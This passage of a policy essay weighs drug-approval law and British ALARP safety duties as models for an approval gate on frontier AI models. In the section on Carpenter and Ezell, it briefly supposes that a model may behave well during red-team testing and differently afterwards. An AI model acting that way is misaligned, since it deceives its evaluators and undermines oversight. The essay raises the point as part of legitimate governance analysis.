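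Neither agency is always the stricter. At its February 2026 meeting, the European committee turned down two FDA-approved programs and recommended a therapy for which the FDA had sent a complete response letter, according to BioCentury's *EMA's CHMP recommends three new orphan drugs, rebuffs two FDA-approved programs* (2026). In both of the 2026 refusals described above, the two agencies had a small or uncontrolled study. The agencies' decisions on such evidence are much less predictable than the agreement figures suggest.

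### The harm a gate prevents

The refusal of thalidomide is the best-known success. The United States had 17 affected births, while West Germany, where people could buy the drug without a prescription for years, had several thousand with less than a third of the population. At the German rate, the United States would have had more than ten thousand. This is about as close to an experiment as drug policy comes, since the same drug went on sale in one country and not in the other. But it is a single case that people remember because the outcome was so terrible, and it can't show how much harm an average refusal prevents. It is also weak evidence for the efficacy rule, which Congress added only afterwards.

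The FDA's review of older drugs provides better evidence for that rule. The 1962 amendments applied to products that had reached the market since 1938, and panels of the National Academy of Sciences assessed whether those products worked. By 1984 the FDA had dealt with nearly all of the 3,443 products. It found 2,225 effective for at least some use and 1,051 not effective. Doctors had been prescribing the ineffective products for years without noticing that they didn't work. The figures count products, many of them combinations of older ingredients, regardless of how widely they were used, so they don't show that a third of prescriptions were useless.

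Regulators also approve some harmful drugs. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010* (2017), Downing and colleagues followed 222 new drugs for a median of 11.7 years and counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the FDA's most prominent kind) and safety announcements. Seventy-one drugs, or 32 percent, had at least one such event, and the first typically came about four years after approval. Events were more common among drugs with accelerated approval and drugs approved close to the FDA's review deadline.

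Only three of the 222 drugs were withdrawn. For most of the others in the 32 percent, the FDA had learned something that changed how doctors should use the drug but not whether they should have it, so the figure is not a rate of mistaken approvals. It may also leave out harms that nobody has detected. The study has no comparison group of drugs that reached patients without review, so it can't be used to estimate how many more problems there would have been without it. The study does show that trials before approval leave a good deal undiscovered, even for products whose risks regulators have studied for decades.

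### The useful drugs it delays

The most influential estimate of the cost is by Sam Peltzman, an American economist, in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Companies introduced more than 40 new drugs a year in the United States before the 1962 amendments, and about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman used data from the earlier period to model how the number of new drugs depended on the size of the market. The model predicted no such fall without the amendments.

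He then estimated the value of the missing drugs from what buyers had been willing to pay for new ones, and weighed it against the money patients no longer wasted on useless products. He thought the waste had been small, because if new drugs had often been useless, doctors would have found out and sales would have dropped. He concluded that the amendments harmed consumers about as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on all their drug purchases.

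Peltzman's method is open to serious objections. The number of new drugs had been falling since 1959, three years before Congress acted, and the thalidomide disaster would have made companies and doctors more cautious regardless of the law. Counting new drugs also gives a minor variant the same weight as a breakthrough, and the FDA maintained in the 1970s that the number of important new drugs had held steady. The most damaging objection comes from the review of older products, because Peltzman's low estimate of waste depends on doctors being able to spot a drug that doesn't work.

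In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) tried to deal with the first problem by comparing the United States with Britain. During the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. This suggests that roughly half of the apparent effect of American law had other causes, though the rest was still large. The comparison is imperfect because Britain set up its own committee to review new drugs after thalidomide, and British companies that wanted American sales had to meet American rules.

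Other critics compared when drugs reached different countries. William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, reported in 1973 that nearly four times as many drugs were available only in Britain as only in the United States, and he popularized the term "drug lag" for the delay. The beta blockers, a group of heart drugs, became the standard example. Later trials showed that they save lives after a heart attack, so the delay harmed American patients. But one beta blocker, practolol, damaged the eyes and caused dangerous scarring inside the abdomen. Its maker took it off general sale in Britain in 1975, and the United States had never approved it. A count of delayed drugs treats practolol's absence from the American market as a loss, even though it protected patients there.

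The lag has since reversed. In an earlier study of drugs approved between 2001 and 2010, Downing and colleagues found that 121 of the 190 drugs that reached both markets arrived first in the United States. One reason is a 1992 law under which companies pay fees to fund faster reviews. Philipson and colleagues estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) that this law saved patients between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life by bringing drugs to market sooner. They put the harm at no more than 56,000 years of life, an upper limit that attributes to the law all the damage done by drugs that companies later withdrew for safety.

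That is a strong case for reviewing drugs quickly, but not for abandoning review, since the FDA still required the same kind of proof. The upper limit is also less cautious than it looks, because it leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market. Requiring approval can keep useful drugs from being developed if the trials would cost too much. This loss is the hardest to measure, because there are no applications or refusals to count and patients don't know what they have missed.

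### Evidence that nobody would otherwise produce

Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, thinks Peltzman's kind of accounting misses the main benefit. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), his history of the FDA, he describes how the agency's demands shaped the modern clinical trial. Patients recover or get worse for many reasons, so neither they nor their doctors can easily tell a good drug from a useless one. A company that can sell its drug untested has little reason to pay for a trial that may show the drug doesn't work. If it must run the trial before it can sell the drug, it will, and doctors can then prescribe new drugs with more confidence.

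A simplified calculation shows how this works. Let p be the chance that a trial succeeds, S the profit from a drug with a successful trial, U the profit from selling it untested, and C the cost of the trial. If a failed trial ends sales, a company that is free to choose runs one only when

pS − C > U

If a company can't sell a drug without a trial, it runs the trial whenever the expected profit from a proven drug exceeds the trial's cost. Take a drug with an even chance of success, a trial that costs $50 million, and profits of $1 billion if the drug is proven and $600 million if it is sold untested. A company free to choose would sell it untested, because running the trial would leave an expected profit of only $450 million. If a trial were required, the company would run it. But if a proven drug would earn only $80 million, as might happen with a rare disease, the expected $40 million wouldn't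 cover the trial, and the company would drop a drug that had an even chance of working. The same requirement therefore produces both the benefit Carpenter describes and the loss Peltzman describes, and which is larger depends on the drug.

Markets that don't require approval before sale provide some evidence for Carpenter's view. American companies can sell dietary supplements without proving that they work, and for decades people took ginkgo extract to protect their memory. The large trial that finally tested this had to be funded mainly with public money. It followed 3,069 older people for about six years and found no reduction in dementia.

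Doctors may also prescribe an approved drug off-label, for an indication that the regulator has never assessed. Radley and colleagues (2006) estimated that off-label use made up 21 percent of prescribing for a set of common drugs in the United States, and that 73 percent of this use had little or no scientific support. Off-label and approved uses involve the same drugs and doctors, so comparing them is informative, but the comparison is imperfect because companies tend to seek approval for the uses where they expect a trial to succeed. A treatment with weak support may also still work. The economist Alexander Tabarrok has cited off-label prescribing to argue that doctors manage well enough without the FDA's judgment on efficacy.

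Evidence from two drugs for irregular heartbeats, encainide and flecainide, counts against him. They suppressed the extra beats that often follow a heart attack, and many doctors assumed that this would prevent sudden death. The U.S. National Institutes of Health paid for a trial to test that assumption. Of 755 patients who took one of the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. The FDA had already approved both drugs for controlling irregular heartbeats, without requiring the companies to test whether they kept heart attack survivors alive.

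An approval requirement therefore produces evidence on the questions the regulator asks, to the standard it sets. After the FDA first refused narsoplimab, Omeros resubmitted it with a comparison against patients outside the trial instead of running a randomized trial, and the FDA approved it. Europe's refusal may give Omeros only a weak reason to run a better study, because the company can now sell the drug in the United States and has few potential patients in Europe.

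## Can a duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable require giving up an activity?

A duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable does not usually require giving up an activity. A firm may have to abandon a dangerous substance or method if it could do the same work more safely, but the High Court has held that British safety law governs how people work, not what work they do. Regulators can still stop an activity, but the powers they use differ from the power to refuse a medicine.

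If ALARP can require a duty-holder to stop an activity, it could support withholding a frontier model almost as directly as medicine law does. Otherwise, it mainly supports better safeguards.

### Who has to prove what

Employers' duties under sections 2 and 3 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* apply only so far as is reasonably practicable. Section 2 requires employers to ensure the health, safety and welfare of their employees at work. Section 3 requires them to conduct their undertakings without exposing anyone else to risk, including members of the public and other firms' workers. Local Government Lawyer reports that in two cases involving the companies Tangerine and Veolia, the Court of Appeal held that both sections require the same level of response.

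In a 1993 case against the trustees of the Science Museum in London, the Court of Appeal held that "risk" in section 3 means the possibility of danger, so the prosecution does not have to show that anyone came to harm. Once the prosecution has shown a risk, section 40 requires the accused to prove, on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not), that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

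This is unusual in criminal law, and in 1975 a member of Parliament asked the government to move the burden to the prosecution. The minister, Harold Walker, refused because defendants would already have considered what was practicable as part of their duty, according to Hansard, the official record of Parliament. Lower courts later disagreed about whether section 40 was compatible with the presumption of innocence. The Court of Appeal accepted that it was in *Davies v Health and Safety Executive* (2002). That decision appears to have settled the question, according to the law firm CMS's *Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and the reverse burden*.

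The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from a coal mine case, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which a miner had died when part of an underground roadway collapsed. According to a summary by the legal charity CASCAIDr, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), the Coal Mines Act 1911 required the owner to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. The owner could escape liability only by proving that doing so had not been reasonably practicable.

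Lord Justice Asquith compared the test to a pair of scales, with the risk on one side and the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble, on the other. This comparison gave rise to the "gross disproportion" rule, under which an owner may omit a precaution only if the risk is insignificant beside the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker added that cost should carry less weight as the risk increases. The case was about securing a roadway, so the judges did not need to consider whether the Board should be mining coal there at all.

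### The sum for a chemical plant

In symbols, HSE's rule lets a duty-holder omit a measure only if

C > D × B

C is the cost of the measure, B is the money value of the harm it would prevent, and D is the disproportion factor. The duty-holder calculates B by multiplying together the number of people an accident would harm, the value of preventing each case, the reduction in the accident's yearly probability, and the number of years the measure would last.

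HSE gives the example of a chemical process with a 1 in 100,000 chance of exploding each year, in a plant with an estimated life of 25 years. The values below are in 2003 prices, and HSE doubles the value for a death from cancer.

| Harm from one explosion | People | Value of preventing one case | Expected harm over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
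| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | | | £9,283 |

The total is small because the plant has only a 1 in 4,000 chance of exploding during its lifetime. HSE thinks a factor above 10 is unlikely here, even though so many people could die. With a factor of 10, the company might have to spend up to about £93,000 to eliminate the risk. It would have to justify using a lower factor.

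Now suppose that a new relief valve would halve the chance of an explosion. The benefit is about £4,640, so the company must fit the valve if it costs £40,000 but may be able to leave it out if it costs £60,000. Even at £60,000, the company's case would be weak. HSE warns that some figures in such calculations may be wrong by a factor of three or more, and a cost that exceeds the limit by less than that is not compelling evidence. Unless the company had used cautious estimates throughout, it could confidently rule out the valve only if the valve cost more than about £139,000.

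HSE's accounting rules also favor safety. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, which covers major hazards, requires a firm to subtract from the cost of a safety measure whatever the measure saves the firm, such as spending on replacing damaged plant. If the firm discounts future sums, it must use a rate of at least 3.5 percent a year for costs but no more than 1.5 percent for safety benefits, so distant costs shrink faster than distant benefits.

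Most firms never do this calculation. HSE decides the great majority of cases by asking whether the firm follows established good practice, and it reserves formal cost-benefit analysis for high hazards and complex or novel situations. A firm cannot use the calculation to avoid good practice unless its alternative is clearly at least as effective.

### The tolerability limits

A firm could satisfy the formula and still leave people in great danger if every further precaution cost far too much. The tolerability limit is meant partly for such cases. For the risk of death, HSE gives approximate boundaries for its three regions in *Reducing risks, protecting people*.

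| Region | Yearly risk of death to one person | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | The activity stops unless the firm can lower the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep it |
| Tolerable | Between the other two regions | The firm keeps the risk ALARP and reviews it periodically |
| Broadly acceptable | Below about 1 in 1,000,000 | Usually nothing more, though the legal duty still applies |

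The limit for workers is high enough that someone exposed to that level of risk for 40 years would have about a 4 percent chance of dying from the job. The limit for the public is ten times stricter and applies when others impose a risk on people "in the wider interest of society".

HSE admits that these limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the yearly death rate was about 1 in 13,000 in agriculture, 1 in 14,600 in mining and quarrying, and 1 in 21,400 in construction. Even these dangerous industries were far below the limit, although an average can hide a small group at much higher risk. Public alarm usually determines whether a risk is judged unacceptable well before the risk reaches a numerical limit.

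HSE has another limit for accidents that would kill many people at once. It regards the risk from a single industrial site as intolerable if the estimated chance of an accident killing 50 or more people exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. At that frequency, an accident killing 50 people would cause an average of one death per century, so the limit mainly reflects the view that many deaths in one disaster are worse than the same number of separate deaths.

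The figure comes from Canvey Island, a town in the Thames estuary surrounded by oil and gas installations. After the operators made improvements, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable, and HSE based its criterion on that judgement. HSE cautions that the criterion may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

The limits still stand as HSE policy, since the agency plans to republish the framework with its principles unchanged. But in 2001 HSE called the figures guidelines to be interpreted with common sense, and some of the criteria for multiple deaths were already under review. The individual limits come from a nuclear document, now published by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), that warns against assuming they apply in every industry. Exceeding a limit is not in itself an offence.

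### The case for taking the activity as given

The High Court dealt with this question in a case about tigers. John Aspinall, who owned two zoos in Kent, encouraged his keepers to bond with dangerous animals by entering their enclosures. After a 500-pound male Siberian tiger killed a keeper, Canterbury City Council served a prohibition notice under the 1974 Act that barred staff from entering the cages of adult tigers. The relevant code of practice also required keepers to stay out.

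Aspinall's company appealed, and The Independent reported that an industrial tribunal lifted the ban by a majority after 14 months. The dispute reached the High Court in 1996, which held in *Langridge, Canterbury City Council v Howletts and Port Lympne Estates* that the Act does not determine "what work could or could not be performed", only how people do it. A task that looks dangerous by ordinary standards may be legitimate because of the employer's aim. The keepers still had to follow safety conditions. The Independent reported that the first set required at least two keepers in a cage at once, until a tribunal changed it at Aspinall's request.

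The council was not trying to close the zoos. Staying out of the cage is an obvious precaution that most zoos take when keeping tigers, but it means giving up the activity if the activity is defined as keeping tigers through close contact with people. The court accepted the company's description of its own work, so the outcome depended heavily on how broadly the activity was defined. An employer could abuse this by describing any dangerous habit as the purpose of the business.

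HSE limits that danger because it expects its exception for designs essential to a business to apply only rarely. For smaller choices, it says inspectors may have to accept a more dangerous component if no other can produce what the business exists to make, but they cannot accept a less safe option just because it is much cheaper.

The way HSE counts costs also makes the test a poor tool for deciding whether an activity should exist. Suppose the chemical plant would earn £50 million over its remaining life, and count that as the cost of closing it. With a factor of 10, the duty would require closure only if the yearly chance of an explosion rose from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 190. At that level, a worker who spent a quarter of the year beside the process, and would die in any explosion that happened while they were there, would face a yearly risk of about 1 in 740, already above the limit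 for workers.

A plant that would earn only £10 million would have to close at a risk of about 1 in 930. Two equally dangerous plants could therefore be treated differently because one made more money, even though a firm's finances are supposed to be irrelevant. The calculation would also leave out whatever customers lost when the plant closed, because only the duty-holder's own costs count. A medicine regulator would make a similar mistake if it ignored what patients lose when it refuses a medicine.

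### The case for counting abandonment as a measure

Safety law also has a hierarchy of controls, an order in which employers must consider precautions, starting with eliminating the hazard. Under the British regulations on hazardous substances, an employer must prevent exposure, for example by not using the substance or by switching to a less harmful one. The employer may rely on ventilation or enclosure only if prevention is not reasonably practicable, and protective equipment such as masks comes last.

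The Edwards judgment gives this view some support. Lord Justice Tucker wrote of weighing the risk against the measures needed to "eliminate" it, and neither he nor Lord Justice Asquith exempted a measure because it would interrupt the work. HSE also counts the cost of a temporary shutdown as part of a firm's sacrifice, so the test can cover stopping for a while.

In *Latimer v AEC* (1953), a negligence case, the House of Lords considered whether an employer should have shut a factory. Heavy rain had flooded the building and left an oily film on the floor. The company spread sawdust but did not have enough for the whole area, and a worker slipped. The judges thought the danger was not serious enough for a reasonable employer to have closed the factory, which implies that a graver danger might have required closing it. But the closure would have lasted only until the floor was safe, and the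 judges were not applying the 1974 Act.

The hierarchy mostly concerns ways of doing a job. The Work at Height Regulations 2005 forbid working at height if it is reasonably practicable to do the work safely in some other way. A window cleaner may have to use a long pole from the ground instead of a ladder. A factory that replaces a poisonous solvent can go on making paint. In both cases the employer changes the method but not the purpose, which is consistent with the tiger judgment.

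That judgment is harder to reconcile with the tolerability limit, above which HSE would normally rule an activity out. HSE also says that a cost-benefit analysis cannot justify an intolerable risk. Yet a firm that has taken every reasonably practicable precaution seems to have a defense under section 40, even if the remaining risk is above the limit. A court could avoid this result by giving cost almost no weight when the risk is extreme, as Lord Justice Tucker's remark might allow. HSE concedes that the courts have given little guidance on the test and have the final word on it.

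Under current case law, the duty can probably require a business to give up a method, but not to give up the business itself. The tiger decision is directly relevant, and the wording of section 3 supports it, since a duty about how to conduct an undertaking presupposes that there is one. But the decision is a single High Court judgment about one zoo, and the Court of Appeal could depart from it in a case where a whole town was at risk.

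### How regulators stop work

Under section 22 of the Act, an inspector who believes an activity involves a risk of serious personal injury can serve a prohibition notice on whoever controls it, even if the firm has broken no law. The notice can take effect at once, and the work may resume when the firm has fixed the problem.

These notices can be very specific. The one in *Mr L Griffiths Others v Northampton Borough Council*, served in March 2020, concerned cutting materials with a circular saw on a temporary work platform at one address. The company could presumably have gone on using the saw on a proper bench. An FDA refusal, by contrast, keeps a drug off the market if trials have not shown that it works, however carefully the company makes it.

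Firms can appeal to an employment tribunal and then to the courts, as a contractor did in *Rotary Yorkshire Ltd v Hague (HM's Health & Safety Inspectors)* (2014). Appeals are about whether the danger was real. In 2018 the Supreme Court considered a notice about corroded stairways on a Chevron offshore platform. It held that the tribunal could take into account later tests showing that the metal was strong enough, and the value of the oil did not affect the decision.

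HSE says that some activities that concern the public and could pose high risks need its consent before they go ahead. The operator of an offshore oil platform cannot operate until HSE has accepted its safety case. If the design does not reduce risks as far as reasonably practicable, HSE can reject the case or ask for a different option. Under separate rules for major chemical sites, the authorities must prohibit operation if a site's measures against major accidents are seriously deficient.

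This resembles an approval process, but the assessors examine only the precautions. An operator can therefore answer their objections by improving the design, which a company whose drug does not work cannot do.

Public concern can lead to a licensing requirement even for activities with a low historical death rate. After four young people died while canoeing in Lyme Bay in 1993, ministers asked for proposals to license commercial providers of adventure activities. Licensing was normally for dangers such as explosives and nuclear installations, but it had support in the public consultation, and the rules came into force in April 1996. The licensing authority had to judge whether a provider could run its canoe trips safely, not whether canoeing was worth the risk.

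Outright bans come closest to a judgement that something is not worth its risk. HSE says it will consider a ban if no control can reduce a risk to a tolerable level, or if society will not accept the risk even with controls that experts consider adequate. It then counts the convenience and choice consumers would lose, which a firm applying the ALARP formula does not. But the ban itself comes from legislation, not from an inspector interpreting the general duty.

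There have been few bans of this kind. Regulations in 1967 banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that vaporizes easily and is very hard to contain. Other rules prohibit pottery glazes containing raw lead and bar people under 18 from certain work in lead smelting and battery manufacture. HSE justified keeping the bans on 2-naphthylamine and raw lead glazes partly on the grounds that industry had good alternatives, so the effort of controlling the original substances would be disproportionate. Potters could still glaze their pots, using lead-free or low-solubility glazes.

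## How well does a medicine-style approval gate fit a frontier model?

The legal part of a medicine-style gate would fit a frontier model fairly well, since a law could forbid release until the developer had satisfied an authority. The scientific part fits badly, because nobody has a trial that can measure a model's worst possible harms the way researchers count strokes and bleeds in a drug trial. A gate at release would also come too late for harm that arises during training or the developer's internal use.

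### What would go in each part of the application

If a developer had to apply for permission to release a model, its application would have a rough counterpart to each part of the company's application to sell its blood thinner in the earlier example.

| Part of the application | Blood thinner | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Product | One molecule at a stated dose | The trained model with its safeguards and tools |
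| Indication | Preventing strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat | A declared use, or a level of access |
| Patient group | People with the condition | Users, and everyone their use affects |
| Comparator | Placebo or an existing blood thinner | The best model already available |
| Trial endpoint | Strokes and major bleeds over a year | Success at useful tasks, and scores on tests of dangerous abilities |
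| Surveillance after release | Doctors' reports and patient registries | Usage logs and incident reports |

Every tablet of the blood thinner contains the same molecule, but a model's behavior depends on its weights (the numbers that training produces), the safeguards around them, and the tools it can use. An authority that approved only the weights would know little about the service people use. If it approved the whole service, it would have to decide which later changes needed a new application.

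The AI Now Institute points out that makers of general-purpose AI are much less likely than drug companies to make specific, testable claims. It also distinguishes the users of an AI system from its subjects. In medicine the patient is normally both, but an employer may buy an AI system to screen job applicants, who had no say in the purchase and may not know about it.

The fair comparison for a new model is with the best one people can already use, because they would still have that one if the new model were refused. The developer would then have to show what the new model adds, which might be little. To measure dangerous abilities, testers can compare people who have the model with people who have only the internet. OpenAI tried this in January 2024 with 100 biology experts and students, who worked on the steps needed to create a biological threat. Those with GPT-4 scored slightly higher,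 but the differences could have been due to chance. The experiment had a control group, like a drug trial, but it measured written answers, a surrogate endpoint in medical terms, rather than attacks.

Surveillance after approval is the one part of the medicines system that could work better for models. Drug companies are often slow to produce evidence after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a finding that companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 study commitments five years after the FDA approved the drugs in 2008. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can see how people use it and can switch it off within hours. But if the developer publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy, and neither the developer nor a regulator can recall them.

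### Carpenter and Ezell's reasons for doubt

Carpenter and Ezell list conditions that medicine regulators need besides legal power, including an identifiable product, a manageable number of known firms, measurable harms, and tests that outsiders can observe. They doubt that frontier AI meets these conditions yet.

The first difficulty is defining the product. Critics have faulted American and European definitions of dangerous general-purpose models for covering too much or too little. Other firms can also make a model more dangerous after its release by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new data, or by adding software that lets it act over many steps. If each altered version counts as a new product, the regulator may face thousands of applications, and if none does, the model in use may differ greatly from the one approved. Regulators can combine evidence from thousands of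 patients because they all took the same molecule, but an incident with one version of a model may reveal little about another.

*A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) still finds no agreed definition of frontier AI. Some definitions compare a model with the most advanced ones of its time, while others also require that it could pose severe risks to public safety. I don't think this is decisive against an approval gate, because drug law had to create its own categories too. Carpenter and Ezell themselves note that the law partly defines what counts as an investigational drug or a new molecule.

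The second difficulty is uncertainty about the harms. Researchers have studied liver damage from drugs for decades, so regulators know what to look for, roughly how often it occurs and what happens to the patients. With frontier AI, regulators may be able to list possible disasters but not estimate their probabilities, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. The list may also omit the disaster that actually happens.

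The usual test is red teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the stress tests that regulators run on financial institutions. The stress tests run before the 2008 crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave well during a test and differently afterwards, which a drug cannot do.

Third, a medicine that causes liver failure injures only the people who take it, but a model can harm people far from its users, including people in countries that refused it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think international agreement on minimum rules matters far more for AI than for medicines.

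A model can be dangerous before release. Many failed drugs sit on companies' shelves with little risk that anyone will seize them for another use, but someone who steals a model's weights has a working copy of the model. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should need approval for large training runs, or even for operating the data centers that hold such models.

Carpenter and Ezell also worry about enforcement. A firm that deploys someone else's model may change the model's risks without having the information needed to test it. More than 60,000 government examiners oversee banks in the United States, while AI developers disclose little and document their work inconsistently. Carpenter and Ezell consider enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk to be the greatest obstacles. The second seems more serious to me, since a government can hire more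 inspectors but cannot get a test for catastrophic risk just by hiring people.

### Why they still consider it plausible

Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out an approval gate. The FDA began without most of the conditions they list. The 1906 drug law let the government inspect and remove products already on sale, but not veto new ones, although a 1902 law had created something like a gate for vaccines. Modern drug review took most of a century to develop, alongside pharmacology and the statistics of clinical trials. On this view, regulators could start with registration, reporting and shared tests of models, and add a veto once they had learned enough to use it.

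Some features of the AI industry would help an approval gate work. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that a regulator could detect it through data centers and their suppliers. High costs may also keep the number of developers small, though cheaper methods could increase it. Countries also don't necessarily compete to have the weakest rules. European drug regulators used to demand less evidence than the FDA, but they moved towards its standards rather than the reverse.

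But learning by experience means that some harm happens before the rules improve. Congress strengthened drug law only after the Elixir Sulfanilamide and thalidomide disasters. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the most severe AI risks may be hard to recover from, which is a reason to set strict rules early. Their historical case is therefore stronger for gradual harms than for a single catastrophe.

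### Where the proposals put the gate

*Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed scheme for the United States, takes its structure from aviation. A developer would need a training authorization before training any model with more than a set amount of computation. The application would describe the model, the timetable, the expected growth in the model's abilities, and the safety and security measures that the regulator had verified.

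During training, the regulator would write a list of requirements for release, called the certification basis, and the developer would plan experiments to meet each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results. If the model passed, it would receive a deployment card stating the conditions of release and the safeguards the developer had to maintain.

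The proposal for the scheme identifies five main problems: developers may deploy models without permission, including internally; regulators may fail to list every requirement; experiments may not reliably show that a model meets them; a computation threshold may let dangerous models through or catch safe ones; and the process may slow American developers. The AI Now Institute is also skeptical of such thresholds, because a model's risk depends on where people use it as well as on its size. The second and third problems are Carpenter and Ezell's measurement problem, which remains because a certification basis organizes the evidence but does not produce it.

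*Certified Safe* counts aviation's safety record in its favor, citing two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024. A collision over Washington in January 2025 killed 67 people, but it concerned flight paths, and certification examines aircraft design. More important for the comparison with medicine, an aircraft maker must show that its aircraft is airworthy but need not show that its benefits outweigh its risks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also moved closer to aviation's approach than to medicine's. Turan (2026), in *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*, reports that he wants mandatory testing and a government power to block or reverse releases, on the model of the Federal Aviation Administration.

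The Ada Lovelace Institute follows the FDA more closely, though its main example is high-risk medical software. It would place gates where a risk can be identified but has not yet spread. A general-purpose model would face one gate before release, because a fault in the model can pass into every product built on it. High-risk applications would face another, where existing agencies would judge a stated use. Before training, developers would only have to notify the regulator and share information.

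The institute proposes starting with lighter approval requirements and stronger disclosure duties until there are agreed tests. Regulators could monitor a small, controlled release, much as they do a clinical trial, and then set thresholds based on what they learned. They would also need money, and the institute cites Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, with more than 1,000 staff and revenue of £140 million, as an indication of scale.

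The AI Now Institute thinks medicine-style approval works best for applications. A regulator can ask whether a system for reading X-rays finds tumors, but it cannot list in advance every harm that the underlying base model might cause. For base models, the institute suggests looking instead to how financial regulators handle risks to the whole financial system, with compulsory documentation as a minimum. It takes no position on whether the United States needs a new agency.

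For ordinary uses, AI Now has the better argument, because the benefit side of the medicine test needs a stated purpose. But when someone asks a chatbot for help with a weapon, there is no separate application for a regulator to refuse. Regulators need the Ada Lovelace Institute's gate at the base model to address that kind of misuse, even though the evidence there will be weaker.

Proposals from 2025 and 2026 have tended to place the approval gate earlier or make it less demanding. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would first require developers to notify the government of large training runs, then to submit a risk assessment, and eventually perhaps to obtain approval. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers approval regulation constitutional in the United States, partly because its procedures would protect developers who disagreed with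 a decision.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a lighter version of a medicine-style gate in July 2026. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, developers would at first submit models voluntarily to an industry-funded body up to 30 days before release. Once the body's tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before release in the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) said industry and government might converge on such a body. But the White House's outgoing AI adviser ruled out formal licensing in July, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

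A review is an approval gate only if someone can use the result to block a release. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, criticized an earlier government plan because its reviewers might not be able to block one. She contrasted AI developers, which test their own models privately, with drug companies, which run trials under FDA rules. The contrast is fair, but drug companies also pay for and run most of their own trials. The trials' independence comes from plans that the FDA has seen in advance, outside doctors and full access to the data, and an AI regulator could demand equivalents of all three.

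### Permission to begin

Refusing to authorize a drug does not protect the people who already took it in trials. The important decision for them is the one to allow human trials, made years earlier. That decision is a better analogy than the refusal for decisions about a model that exists but that nobody outside the company can use.

Before an American company first gives a new drug to people, it must file an investigational new drug application. The application contains the results of laboratory and animal tests, details of how the company makes the drug, and a plan for the trial. The FDA has 30 days to examine it. If the agency does not object and an ethics board has approved the trial, the trial may begin.

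The FDA objects by imposing a clinical hold, an order that delays a trial or suspends one under way. It can impose one if participants would face an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, if the investigators are not qualified, or if the company has supplied too little information to assess the risks. It can also put a later trial on hold if the plan clearly cannot answer the trial's question. A partial hold stops only some of the work, such as giving a higher dose. The company may resume once it has corrected the problems and the FDA has agreed. The FDA has 30 days to respond after the company submits a complete answer.

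Before allowing trials of a drug, the FDA asks whether the risk is reasonable given what the company knows and what precautions it will take. The company does not yet have to prove that the drug works, because the trials will test that. This standard suits an unreleased model better than the full benefit-risk test, because the developer may need to use the model to find out what it can do.

A hold can also matter even if it is temporary. In May 2018 the FDA put a planned trial of a gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease on hold until the treatment's makers answered its questions. The agency lifted the hold that October and approved the treatment, now called Casgevy, in December 2023. An AI regulator with a similar power could, for example, stop a developer from giving a model access to the internet without deciding whether the public should ever have the model.

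Approval to start a drug trial doesn't guarantee that the drug is safe. In March 2006 six healthy men in London received TGN1412, an antibody that British regulators had cleared for its first human trial. The dose was one five-hundredth of a dose that had appeared safe in monkeys, yet all six men suffered organ failure. The researchers had treated them only minutes apart. European guidance afterwards advised giving a risky new drug to one person first and waiting before treating others. The equivalent for a model would be to test it in isolation, then let a few staff use it, and only then connect it to other systems.

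The comparison is weaker for internal use of a model, which is harder to observe than a clinical trial. Trials take place in hospitals, where independent doctors see the patients and ethics boards review the plans, whereas a developer's staff use a model on the company's own computers. A regulator may be able to detect a large training run from its demand for computing power, but would find it much harder to tell whether staff had begun using the finished model. *Certified Safe* lists such covert internal deployment among the main enforcement problems and recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers.

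Some developers also use their models to help build the next ones. Lorica is generally cautious about new regulation, but in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026) he considers it practical in principle to require an evaluation before such use. He asks, however, who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model was safe enough. The FDA does both for drugs. A developer that did both for its own models would be like a drug company that decided by itself to start human trials.

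Even a clinical hold is not a precedent for blocking training. Chemists generally don't need the FDA's permission to make a new molecule in a laboratory, because the danger to patients begins when someone takes it. If training is dangerous, or if the main fear is that the model will be stolen, a different precedent is needed. The 2025 proposal for approving training runs cites high-risk biological experiments and rocket launches, where the authorities must be satisfied before the work starts.

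### Many uses, and harm to other people

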